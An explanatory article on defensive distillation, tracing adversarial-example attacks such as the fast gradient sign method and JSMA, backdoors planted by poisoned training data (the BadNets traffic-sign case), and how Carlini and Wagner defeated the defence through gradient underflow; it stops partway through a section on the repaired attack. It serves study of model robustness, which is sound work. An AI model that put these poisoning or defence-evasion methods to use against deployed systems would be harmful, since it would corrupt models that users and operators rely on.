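# Defensive distillation against adversarial examples, and distillation as a defence against poisoned data and backdoors

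## What are adversarial examples, backdoors and distillation?

Defensive distillation trains a neural network so that small, deliberate changes to an input should no longer change the network's prediction. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* and reported that it stopped nearly all of the attacks they tried. Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke it with stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Distillation, which means training one network to imitate another, is older than this defence. Researchers have since also applied it to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network during training.

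### How a classifier reaches a prediction

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns a probability for each class it can recognise. Much of this research uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, for which the input is 784 numbers (28 × 28 pixels) and the output is ten probabilities. The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

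Training sets the network's weights using gradients, which measure how fast the network's error changes when each weight changes slightly. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and compute a gradient with respect to the pixels instead. The attacker can then see which pixels affect the prediction most, and whether to brighten or darken them.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, showed this on a network trained to round two numbers and compute their logical AND. For the input (1, 0.37) the network returned 0.11, close to the correct answer of 0. For (1, 0.43), which also rounds to (1, 0), it returned 0.95. The derivative with respect to the second input spikes sharply between those two points and is small elsewhere, so an attacker who can compute it knows where a tiny change will flip the answer.

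### Adversarial examples: changing the input after training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, after the model was trained, so that the model misclassifies it. The attacker changes only the input, not the model. The definition has changed little in a decade. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) calls *x̃* adversarial if it looks natural, lies very close to a real input *x*, and makes the network give the wrong output.

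The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In that paper, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered varied photographs almost invisibly and got a well-known image classifier to label every one an ostrich. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the classifier's label for a photograph of a panda by shifting each pixel value by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that the new label was "gibbon".

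Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

Researchers disagreed about why such small changes work. Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as rare "pockets" in the input space, which random sampling would seldom hit. Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that a network is vulnerable because it behaves too much like a linear function. For a score that is a weighted sum of *n* pixels, with weights of average size *m*, an attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by ε*mn*. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and a step of 0.1, the score moves by 7.84, although no pixel has moved by more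 than a tenth of its range. Random noise has no such effect because its contributions tend to cancel. If this explanation is right, a defence that only smooths over a few blind spots would probably not help much.

An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks this access but can often succeed without it, because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability. In MNIST tests by Szegedy and colleagues, a network misclassified 20.3% of the adversarial examples made for a small network of a different size, but made no errors on images with random noise of greater magnitude. A black-box attacker can therefore train a substitute model, make adversarial examples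 for it, and use them against the target, which is why Carlini and Wagner consider white-box access a realistic assumption.

### How large is a small change?

Any claim about robustness depends on how the tester measures the distance between the original and the altered input. Three measures are common. Suppose an image has three pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an attacker changes them from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The differences are 0, 0.3 and −0.4.

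- L0 counts the changed pixels: 2.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(0² + 0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any one pixel: 0.4.

If the attacker instead changes all three pixels by 0.1, L0 rises to 3, while L2 falls to about 0.17 and L∞ to 0.1. Because the measures can rank the same two changes differently, a network that resists attacks kept small by one measure may still be fooled by attacks kept small by another. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three matches human perception exactly; they used all three because earlier work had.

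### Two early attacks

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the image, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here *J* is the error, θ the weights and *y* the correct label. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces *y* with the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The method takes little compute because it needs only one gradient computation, but it does not look for the smallest change that would work. The method limits L∞. (Papernot and colleagues' paper on defensive distillation describes it as minimising Euclidean distance, which does not fit the original derivation.) With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, which is a large step but leaves the digits legible, a multi-layer network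 misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from the same paper as the AND network, changes few pixels, to keep L0 small, but changes them a lot. It computes the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel, and uses it to find the pair of pixels that most raises the target class's output while lowering the others. It alters that pair and repeats until the network outputs the target class or the attack reaches a limit on changed pixels.

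The attack changes pixels in pairs because few single pixels both raise the target class's score and lower the other classes' scores, but one pixel can make up for what another lacks. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a pixel that raises the target score at a rate of 5 but also raises the other classes by 0.1, and a second pixel that lowers the target by 0.5 and the others by 6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the other classes by 5.9. On MNIST the attack produced the chosen class in 97.10% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784.

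The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during learning and trains the network to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it cut the error rate on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Backdoors: corrupting the training

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a network acquires during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant one with poisoned samples, which are training examples they have inserted or altered. The attacker copies some training images, adds the trigger to each, and labels the copies with the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the network to output when the trigger is present. During training, the network learns to associate the trigger with the target class, much as it learns any other useful feature.

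Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, put a backdoor in a classifier of American traffic signs. Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and they used poisoned images to train the network to classify stop signs with that square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

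Such an attack is measured by clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered test inputs, and attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. A successful backdoor keeps both high. The backdoored traffic-sign network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it only on ordinary signs would see little wrong. But it classified 90.3% of stop signs with yellow squares as speed-limit signs.

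Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads one already trained. Their attacker therefore controls the whole training process and could even set the weights by hand. In much other work on poisoning, the attacker controls only part of the training data. A defender who trains the network can look for poisoned samples, but one who only receives the trained network must repair the network itself.

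Further training on clean data does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network that recognised American traffic signs and retrained its last layers to recognise Swedish ones. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs but 61.6% on signs with the trigger, a sticker. The same sticker lowered the accuracy of a network trained without the backdoor by only 2.5 percentage points.

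Stickers on a road sign can also serve as adversarial examples, so the two threats may look alike. But an attacker has to search for a pattern that fools a network trained without tampering, while an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any pattern, including an inconspicuous one. A defence against one threat does not necessarily work against the other. The paper on defensive distillation dealt only with altered inputs and left attacks during training to future work.

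### Distillation as a way of shrinking models

Distillation began as a way to compress models. A large network, or a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, is often accurate but too slow or expensive to deploy. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the large network or group, the teacher. The inputs used to train the student are called the distillation data, and they need no labels of their own because the teacher's outputs serve as labels. Dataset distillation is a different technique that synthesises small training sets.

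Building on earlier compression work, Ba and Caruana trained students with a single main hidden layer to match their teachers' logits in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013). On a speech-recognition benchmark, a shallow network trained directly on the data had an error rate of 23.1%. A student of about the same size, taught by an ensemble of nine deeper networks, had an error rate of 21.6%, slightly better than a three-layer network trained directly on the data (21.9%). However, *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) reported that shallow image classifiers are much less accurate than deep convolutional ones with the same number of parameters, even when trained to imitate a teacher.

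Ba and Caruana preferred logits to probabilities because the softmax discards information. A teacher with logits (10, 20, 30) gives its third class a probability of more than 0.9999, so a student trained on the probabilities learns practically nothing about the other two classes. The logits still show that the teacher scores the second class well above the first.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, found a more general solution and gave distillation its name. They divided the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

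pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class *i* and pᵢ its probability. Ordinary classifiers use T = 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even without changing their order, as logits of 4, 2 and 0 show:

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.867 | 0.367 |
| B | 2 | 0.117 | 0.332 |
| C | 0 | 0.016 | 0.301 |

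Each column of probabilities is a soft label, a full vector of class probabilities used as a training target. A hard label would be (1, 0, 0), which identifies only the correct class, A. The soft label also shows that B is a more plausible mistake than C, and at T = 20 the probabilities of B and C are large enough to influence what the student learns. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking the BMW for a carrot.

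The trained teacher produces soft labels for the distillation data at a high temperature, and the student trains to match them at the same temperature. Where correct labels are available, the student also trains on them at T = 1, usually with a much lower weight. After training, the student's temperature returns to 1.

A high temperature also shrinks the gradients from the soft labels, so combining soft and hard labels requires a correction. For each logit of the student, the gradient from the soft labels is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, where qᵢ is the student's probability and pᵢ the teacher's. If the student starts with equal logits, so that every qᵢ is one third, and learns from the teacher in the table, the gradient for class A is −0.53 at T = 1 but only −0.0017 at T = 20. Multiplying the smaller gradient by T², here 400, brings it back to a similar size, −0.68. Hinton and colleagues recommend this factor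 so that changing the temperature does not upset the balance between soft and hard labels.

On MNIST, a large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller network trained on hard labels made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it also learned from the large network's soft labels at T = 20.

In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the distillation data, so the student never saw one. At first it missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias term for that class, a single number, was too low. After they raised it, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. It had evidently learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's soft labels for other digits. A student can therefore learn something from its teacher that no example in the distillation data shows, which is a concern if the teacher has a backdoor.

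## How does defensive distillation work, and what did its first tests show?

Hinton and colleagues had distilled large networks into smaller ones. Papernot and colleagues also used soft labels, but not to compress the network. They trained a second network of the same size on the first one's predictions, hoping the second would be less likely to change its answer when an attacker altered the pixels.

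Defensive distillation was designed to leave the network's architecture and running speed alone, preserve its accuracy, and work for altered inputs close to the training data. These requirements ruled out several existing ideas. Its designers rejected weight decay, which penalises large weights, because they expected it to make the network underfit. Penalties on the network's derivatives slow down training and constrain the network only very near the training images. Adversarial training had helped only a little against JSMA, the attack that alters a few pixels a lot. In the paper that introduced JSMA, Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 adversarial examples to the MNIST training set. The attack's success rate against the retrained network fell by 7.2%, although the average share of pixels it altered rose by 37.5%.

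### The training procedure

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Choose a temperature T above 1, and train a first network (the teacher) on the ordinary hard labels with its softmax at that temperature.
2. Run the teacher on its own training images, still at temperature T, and replace each hard label with the probabilities that the teacher returns.
3. Train a second network (the student), with the same architecture, on the same images and the new soft labels, again at temperature T.
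4. Set the student's temperature back to 1 and deploy it.

Papernot and colleagues describe a training image of a badly written 7 that looks like a 1. The teacher assigns a probability of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1, and the student then trains to reproduce those probabilities.

Besides the size of the student, the procedure differs from Hinton and colleagues' in how it trains both networks. The student trains only on soft labels, and the distillation data are the original training images. The teacher trains at the high temperature from the start, whereas Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of a teacher they had already trained. The method requires a second training run, but the finished network classifies images as fast as an undefended one. It works only for classifiers with a softmax output, because both the soft labels and the temperature depend on the softmax.

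### What soft labels might add

Papernot and colleagues offered a theoretical case for the defence, which they described as an initial step and not a definitive argument. It starts with the quantity that each network minimises during training, the cross-entropy. For a single image *X* whose correct class is *t*, the two versions are:

- hard label: −log F_t(X)
- soft label: −Σᵢ Fᵢ(X) · log Fᵈᵢ(X)

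Here *F* is the teacher's probabilities and *Fᵈ* is the student's. With a hard label, the error keeps falling as the correct class's probability approaches 1, however ambiguous the image is. Papernot and colleagues argued that this makes a network overconfident, since images can share features across classes. For example, an 8 includes shapes that also occur in a 3. With a soft label, every class contributes to the error in proportion to the probability the teacher gave it. The researchers expected the student to fit the training images less tightly and to behave more sensibly on inputs near them.

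They also pointed out a difficulty with this reasoning. The soft-label error splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(F(X)) + KL(F(X) ‖ Fᵈ(X))

The first part is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, which the student cannot influence. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only when they are identical. A perfectly trained student would therefore match its teacher, including its weaknesses. Papernot and colleagues replied that real training is imperfect, because it uses a finite number of images and only approximates the best solution. They added that the student did resist attacks better in their experiments. But this reply does not explain why the imperfections should make the student harder to fool rather than easier.

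Papernot and colleagues' own measurements of confidence also fit poorly with the argument. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they averaged the probability that the student assigned to its prediction, counting each mistake as zero. The average rose from 71.85% for a student distilled at T = 1 to 81.06% for one distilled at T = 20. The second student classified 81.39% of the images correctly, so its average confidence on those images must have been about 99.6%. Soft labels, at least at this temperature, did not remove the overconfidence that Papernot and colleagues blamed on hard labels. Carlini and Wagner describe the large temperature as a way to force the student to be more confident.

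### What a high temperature does to the gradients

The more important argument concerns gradients. If a network's outputs barely respond to small changes in the pixels, an attacker should need larger changes to fool it. Papernot and colleagues therefore worked out how the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that JSMA uses, depends on the temperature. With zᵢ for the logit of class *i* and xⱼ for pixel *j*, their result can take this form:

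∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (Fᵢ / T) · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

The sum compares the pixel's effect on the logit of class *i* with its effect on the other logits. T divides the whole expression and also divides the logits inside each probability. Papernot and colleagues concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks every entry of the Jacobian.

If the logits for classes A, B and C are 4, 2 and 0, and a pixel raises A's logit at a rate of 1 without changing the other two, the formula reduces to F_A(1 − F_A)/T. At T = 1, A has a probability of 0.867 and the derivative is about 0.115. At T = 20, A has a probability of 0.367 and the derivative is about 0.012, a tenth as large.

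However, raising the temperature does not reduce the derivative for all logits. If the logits are 40, 20 and 0, the network gives A a probability of almost 1 at T = 1, and the derivative is only about 0.000000002. Raising the temperature to 20 lowers that probability and increases the derivative to about 0.011. A very confident network has tiny gradients at T = 1, regardless of the temperature used in training.

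Dividing all the logits by the temperature T never changes which of them is largest. If an attacker alters an image so that its logits go from (4, 2, 0) to (2, 4, 0), the network misclassifies it at both T = 1 and T = 20. For fixed logits, the nearest adversarial example is therefore the same distance away at every temperature. Papernot and colleagues also argued that the effort an attacker needs rises with T, and becomes infinite as the outputs approach a constant. But this is the effort needed to shift the probabilities by a given amount. Temperature alone does not affect robustness as they define it, which is the smallest change to the input that flips the predicted class, averaged over inputs.

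Any real gain must come from how training at a high temperature changes the weights, and through them the logits. The derivation gives small gradients at the training temperature, but the defender deploys the student at T = 1. Papernot and colleagues expected the smoothness to persist because resetting the temperature leaves the weights unchanged, but they relied on intuition here and said the point needed further formal analysis. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found that training at temperature T makes the logits about T times larger, which is why the gradients vanish at T = 1.

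### The appeal to learning theory

Papernot and colleagues also tried to show that distillation helps a network generalise, or perform well on inputs it has not seen. They used a theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues about stable learning rules, which are rules whose loss on any example hardly changes when one item in the training set is replaced. According to the theorem, if a stable rule also gets close to the lowest possible loss on its training data, its expected loss on new data approaches the best achievable.

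To apply the theorem, they imagined two training sets that differ in a single image. They argued that, at a suitable temperature, the teachers trained on these two sets produce almost the same soft labels, so their students should also be similar. Each student also minimises its loss on the training data, so both of the theorem's conditions hold and the student generalises well.

They admitted they had not proved that a distilled network generalises *better* than one trained without distillation. Training a deep network is a non-convex problem, so it isn't guaranteed to find the lowest loss, and they knew of no good theoretical results on what deep networks can learn.

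Raising the temperature is enough to make soft labels stable. With the logits held fixed, higher temperatures push every soft label towards the same vector, which gives each of the N classes a probability of 1/N. Labels from any two teachers then agree, but only because they contain almost no information about the image.

The theorem also applies only to new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Papernot and colleagues note in the same paper that adversarial examples need not come from that distribution, because an attacker crafts them specifically to break what the network has learned. So even a complete proof that the student generalises better in the theorem's sense would not show that it resists attack.

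### How the tests worked

Because the theory was so incomplete, the case for defensive distillation rested on experiments. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on MNIST's 60,000 training images and a wider one on CIFAR-10's 50,000. Both had nine layers: two pairs of convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer that shrinks the image, then two fully connected layers and the softmax. Without distillation, the MNIST network classified 99.51% of its test images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network classified 80.95% correctly.

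They ran JSMA as a white-box attack on each network. They took 100 random test images from each collection and tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine other classes, for 900 attempts per network. On MNIST, the attack raised each chosen pixel to its maximum value. An attempt counted as a failure if the network still did not output the target class after the attack had altered the maximum of 112 features (input values).

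The limit of 112 comes from the first tests of JSMA, in which Papernot and colleagues let the attack alter at most 14.5% of an image's 784 pixels. Because JSMA changes two pixels at a time, it could alter up to 112 pixels, or 14.29%, in 56 steps. The researchers also showed altered digits to people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants named the correct digit for 95.3% of unaltered images, 90% of images with less than 14.29% of their pixels altered, and 71% of images above that level. The limit is therefore sensible on MNIST, because people often misread digits altered beyond it. The participants saw only digits, so the study doesn't support the same limit of 112 features on CIFAR-10.

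When Papernot and colleagues introduced JSMA, they took derivatives of the logits rather than the final probabilities, because the softmax produced extreme derivative values that made the attack less accurate. When they tested defensive distillation, however, they used the probabilities, as they told Carlini and Wagner in a personal communication. The derivatives therefore passed through the softmax, whose temperature the defence changes between training and deployment.

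### Attack success at each temperature

The success rate of JSMA fell steeply as the distillation temperature rose:

| Distillation temperature | Attack success on CIFAR-10 (%) | Attack success on MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89 | 95.89 |
| 1 | 92.78 | 91 |
| 2 | 87.67 | 82.23 |
| 5 | 67 | 24.67 |
| 10 | 47.56 | 6.78 |
| 20 | 18.23 | 1.34 |
| 30 | 13.23 | 1.44 |
| 40 | 9.34 | 0.45 |
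| 50 | 6.23 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 5.11 | 0.45 |

(For CIFAR-10 at T = 20, the running text of Papernot and colleagues gives a fall from 89.9% to 16.76%, which does not match their table.)

At T = 100, the attack produced its target class in about 4 of 900 attempts on MNIST and 46 of 900 on CIFAR-10. Above T = 20, the number of successes on MNIST varied between roughly 4 and 13, which is too few to rank those temperatures. The overall fall is far too large to be chance. Carlini and Wagner saw the same trend when they re-ran JSMA at rising temperatures, but temperature made no difference to their own stronger attack.

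The protection seems to come more from the raised temperature than from the soft labels. The students in the T = 1 row learned from a teacher's probabilities without a raised temperature. The attack still succeeded against them 91% of the time on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it succeeded slightly more often than against the undefended network. The MNIST result is weak evidence, because a network that is nearly certain of every digit produces soft labels that are almost hard. On CIFAR-10, however, Papernot and colleagues report that the network's highest probability averaged only 0.72 at T = 1. The student there was no harder to fool, even though it received a good deal of information about how the classes relate if the labels for the training images were about as soft.

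Papernot and colleagues also compared defensive distillation with label smoothing, which softens every hard label by a fixed rule, for example by giving the correct class 0.9 and dividing the remaining 0.1 equally among the others. Smoothed labels contain no information about which mistakes are plausible. The attack succeeded in 86% of attempts against a network trained this way, so avoiding hard labels was evidently not enough on its own. Unless that network was also trained at a high temperature, the comparison does not show that the teacher's knowledge of the classes makes the difference. A more direct control would be a network trained once, on hard labels, at T = 100 and deployed at T = 1, but the table does not include one.

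Raising the temperature brings less and less benefit beyond a certain point, which Papernot and colleagues call the elbow of the curve. They suggest that the softmax output is by then almost uniform and cannot become much smoother. The CIFAR-10 network's highest probability averaged 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40, and a uniform output over ten classes would give 0.10. However, the elbow is less clear in the CIFAR-10 results than this explanation suggests, because the attack's success rate still fell by almost half between T = 40 and T = 100.

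The defence changed accuracy on clean images only slightly. At T = 20, the MNIST student classified 99.05% of the test images correctly, down from 99.51%, while the CIFAR-10 student improved from 80.95% to 81.39%. Across all the temperatures Papernot and colleagues tried, accuracy fell by less than 1.28% on MNIST and by at most 1.37% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this part of the result in their own implementation. Their MNIST network reached 99.4% without the defence and 99.1% with it at T = 100. Papernot and colleagues recommended that defenders find a suitable temperature by experiment, and suggested T = 20 for their own MNIST network.

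### Gradients smaller by a factor of 10³⁰

To test whether smaller gradients explained the result, Papernot and colleagues measured the average size of the derivatives for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without distillation, the average was above 0.001 for 4,763 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for only 8. With distillation at T = 100, it was above 0.001 for only 172 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908. They described this as a reduction by factors larger than 10³⁰ and took it as evidence that the network had become smoother around the test images.

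The experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and rounds to zero below about 10⁻⁴⁵. An average below 10⁻⁴⁰ therefore probably means that most of the derivatives had rounded to zero. This is an inference, since Papernot and colleagues did not report how many were exactly zero. If it is right, the attack had no information about which pixels to change, and the small average does not show that changing them would have had little effect.

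JSMA uses derivatives only to rank pairs of pixels, then alters the best pair by a fixed amount. If distillation had divided every derivative by 10³⁰ and the computer had stored the results exactly, the ranking would have been the same and the attack would have altered the same pixels. Small gradients alone therefore cannot explain why the attack failed. Either the network required many more altered pixels, or the derivatives had become too small or too distorted to guide the search. Running only this attack does not show which explanation is correct.

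### Did attackers really need to change 14% of the pixels?

Papernot and colleagues also measured robustness directly. The ideal measure would be the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image, averaged over all images it might be given. Nobody can search every possible change, so they estimated this average with JSMA. For each of the 10,000 test images, they ran the attack towards all nine wrong classes and kept the attempt that altered the fewest features, then averaged the results.

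On MNIST, the estimated average share of pixels an attacker must change rose from 1.55% without distillation to 13.79% at T = 20, an increase of 790%. The original paper also gives the second figure as 14.08%. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at T = 50, an increase of 556%. Carlini and Wagner restated the MNIST result as an increase from 2% to 14%.

The MNIST figure is close to the point at which the attack gave up, 112 of 784 pixels (14.3%), so it may partly reflect that limit rather than the distance to the nearest adversarial example. This is also an inference, and it depends on how Papernot and colleagues counted images for which every attempt failed. In their earlier tests of JSMA, they counted each failed attempt as the maximum distortion when they averaged over all samples.

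A rough calculation suggests that failed attacks could account for nearly all of the 13.79% average. At T = 20, about 12 of the 900 attempts on MNIST succeeded, so at least 88 of the 100 images resisted all nine attempts. If the wider test set behaved similarly and each resistant image counted as 14.3%, those images would contribute about 12.6 percentage points to the average. A limit of 200 pixels might have produced a higher figure for the same network.

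The baseline of 1.55%, or about 12 pixels, doesn't have this problem, because the attack usually succeeded against the undefended network. But it is still only an upper bound on the smallest change needed. JSMA picks the best pair of pixels at each step and never goes back, so it can miss an adversarial example that needs fewer changes. The 790% increase therefore compares the number of pixels that was enough to fool the undefended network with the number at which the attack mostly stopped without fooling the distilled one.

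The limit of 112 features is less of a concern on CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the limit is about 3.6% of them, well above the reported average of 2.56%. More attacks also succeeded on CIFAR-10, so more of the average comes from adversarial examples that the attack found.

### A second attack, and the claim about an arms race

Papernot and colleagues had tested only one attack and one measure of distance, the number of altered features, and left others to future work. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) tested another attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same small amount ε. They repeated the MNIST set-up, trained students at temperatures from 1 to 100, and attacked each with all 10,000 test images. With ε at 0.3, the attack succeeded 88.03% of the time against the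 undefended network and less than 1.5% of the time against the student trained at T = 100.

This was a useful addition because the fast gradient sign method spreads its changes over the whole image, while JSMA concentrates them in a few pixels. A defence that only made single pixels less influential could have passed the original test and failed this one. But both attacks stop working if the derivatives round to zero. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each derivative, so, like JSMA, it would take the same step if all the derivatives shrank by the same factor. A derivative of zero has no sign, however, so the pixel does not move. If JSMA failed because of this rounding, the new attack would have failed for the same reason, and its failure adds less support for the defence than it seems to.

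Papernot and colleagues claimed that their defence would not start an arms race, in which attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Neither test could support so broad a claim. The fast gradient sign method, designed by Goodfellow and colleagues, and JSMA both predated defensive distillation, and no one in these experiments had tried to design an attack against the defence. Papernot and McDaniel dated their report 19 July 2016, and Carlini and Wagner published an attack adapted to defensive distillation the same month.

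## Why did the first attacks fail, and how were they repaired?

JSMA failed against defensive distillation largely because of rounding. Carlini and Wagner found that a distilled network produces very large logits, which make the derivatives of its probabilities so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to zero. Adversarial examples still existed close to the original images. When Carlini and Wagner modified JSMA slightly to correct for the size of the logits, it found adversarial examples for 96.4% of images. They then designed three stronger attacks, which succeeded on every image they tried.

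### Why the logits grow

Cross-entropy training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1. At temperature T, the softmax divides every logit by T, so a network needs logits about T times larger to reach the same probability. The teacher learns to produce these large logits, and so does the student when it is trained to match the teacher's soft labels at the same temperature. Resetting the temperature to 1 removes the division but leaves the logits large, so the student's output probabilities are much closer to 0 or 1 than an ordinary network's.

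Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST by measuring the L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values). The norm averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as much. It varied widely in both networks, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 457 respectively.

This measurement is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Papernot and colleagues that protection levels off at high temperatures because the softmax output is almost uniform. A network whose logits have grown 83-fold to offset a temperature of 100 is nearly as confident at that temperature as an ordinary network is at T = 1.

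### A worked example with two classes

Suppose an ordinary network gives an image logits of 4 for class A and 0 for class B. The probability of A is p = 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982, and the derivative of p with respect to A's logit is p(1 − p), or about 0.018. That is small, but an attacker can use it. A network distilled at T = 100 would give the same image logits of about 400 and 0:

| Network | Logits | p(1 − p) | Stored as a 32-bit number |
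|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (4, 0) | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Distilled, deployed at T = 1 | (400, 0) | about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0 |
| Distilled, logits divided by 100 | (4, 0) | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The derivative in the second row is far below the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number, about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores it as zero. Dividing the logits by 100 makes the derivative large enough to store, and the predicted class is A in all three rows. An attacker can therefore search for an adversarial example on the rescaled network and use it against the deployed one.

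The gap between the logits does not have to reach 400 before the attacker loses information. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17, whereas B's probability does not round to 0 until the gap is about 103. Between those points the gradient survives in a distorted form. For an image whose correct class is *y*, the derivative of the cross-entropy *J* with respect to pixel *j* is:

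∂J/∂xⱼ = (p_y − 1) · ∂z_y/∂xⱼ + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ · ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ

When p_y rounds to 1, the first term disappears, and the gradient loses the information about how to lower the correct class's logit. Only the tiny terms for the other classes remain. Yu, Xu and colleagues identify rounding and underflow to zero as reasons why attacks based on cross-entropy make networks look more robust than they are (*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, 2025).

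Carlini and Wagner report that two other early attacks, L-BFGS and DeepFool, also fail on distilled networks because the gradient of the softmax output is almost always zero. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general optimisation routine, to search for an image close to the original with a low cross-entropy for the target class. DeepFool, an untargeted attack, treats the network as if it were linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary and repeats. L-BFGS works again if the attacker divides the logits by T, or replaces the cross-entropy with an objective that uses the logits directly.

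The designers of the defence later accepted much of this diagnosis. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) wrote that the defence destroys the gradients that the fast gradient sign method and JSMA need, and referred to "numerical instabilities" in the original mechanism.

### Why JSMA also failed on the logits

According to Carlini and Wagner, returning to the original form of JSMA does not repair the attack. That version uses the derivatives of the logits, which do not vanish because they never pass through the softmax, but it fails for a different reason.

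For each pair of pixels, JSMA adds up the effect on the target class's logit (α) and the effect on all the other logits together (β). Among pairs with a positive α and a negative β, it picks the one with the largest −αβ. JSMA therefore gives a change of 10 the same weight in any logit, although the effect on the prediction can be very different. Raising the lowest logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability practically zero, while lowering the highest from 10 to 0 may change the prediction completely. JSMA could reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 because it also raises the logit of the least likely class by 15. Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits T times larger.

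Larger logits cannot fully explain why this version of JSMA fails. If distillation multiplied every logit by exactly 100, JSMA would rank the pixel pairs in the same order and alter the same pixels as before. Distillation must also change the logits relative to one another, which Carlini and Wagner did not measure.

*Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also reports that some attacks on the logits fail against distilled networks, and attributes this to large logits becoming much larger and small ones much smaller. It proposes comparing only two logits. This avoids the flaw in JSMA, whatever its exact cause, because classes with no chance of being predicted no longer affect which pixels the attack chooses.

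### The repaired JSMA

Carlini and Wagner made three changes to JSMA. They took derivatives of the probabilities after dividing the logits by T, replaced the product −αβ with the difference α − β, and altered one pixel at a time instead of two. With F̂ for the rescaled probabilities, the attack picks the pixel *p* with the highest value of:

2 · ∂F̂ₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂F̂ⱼ/∂xₚ

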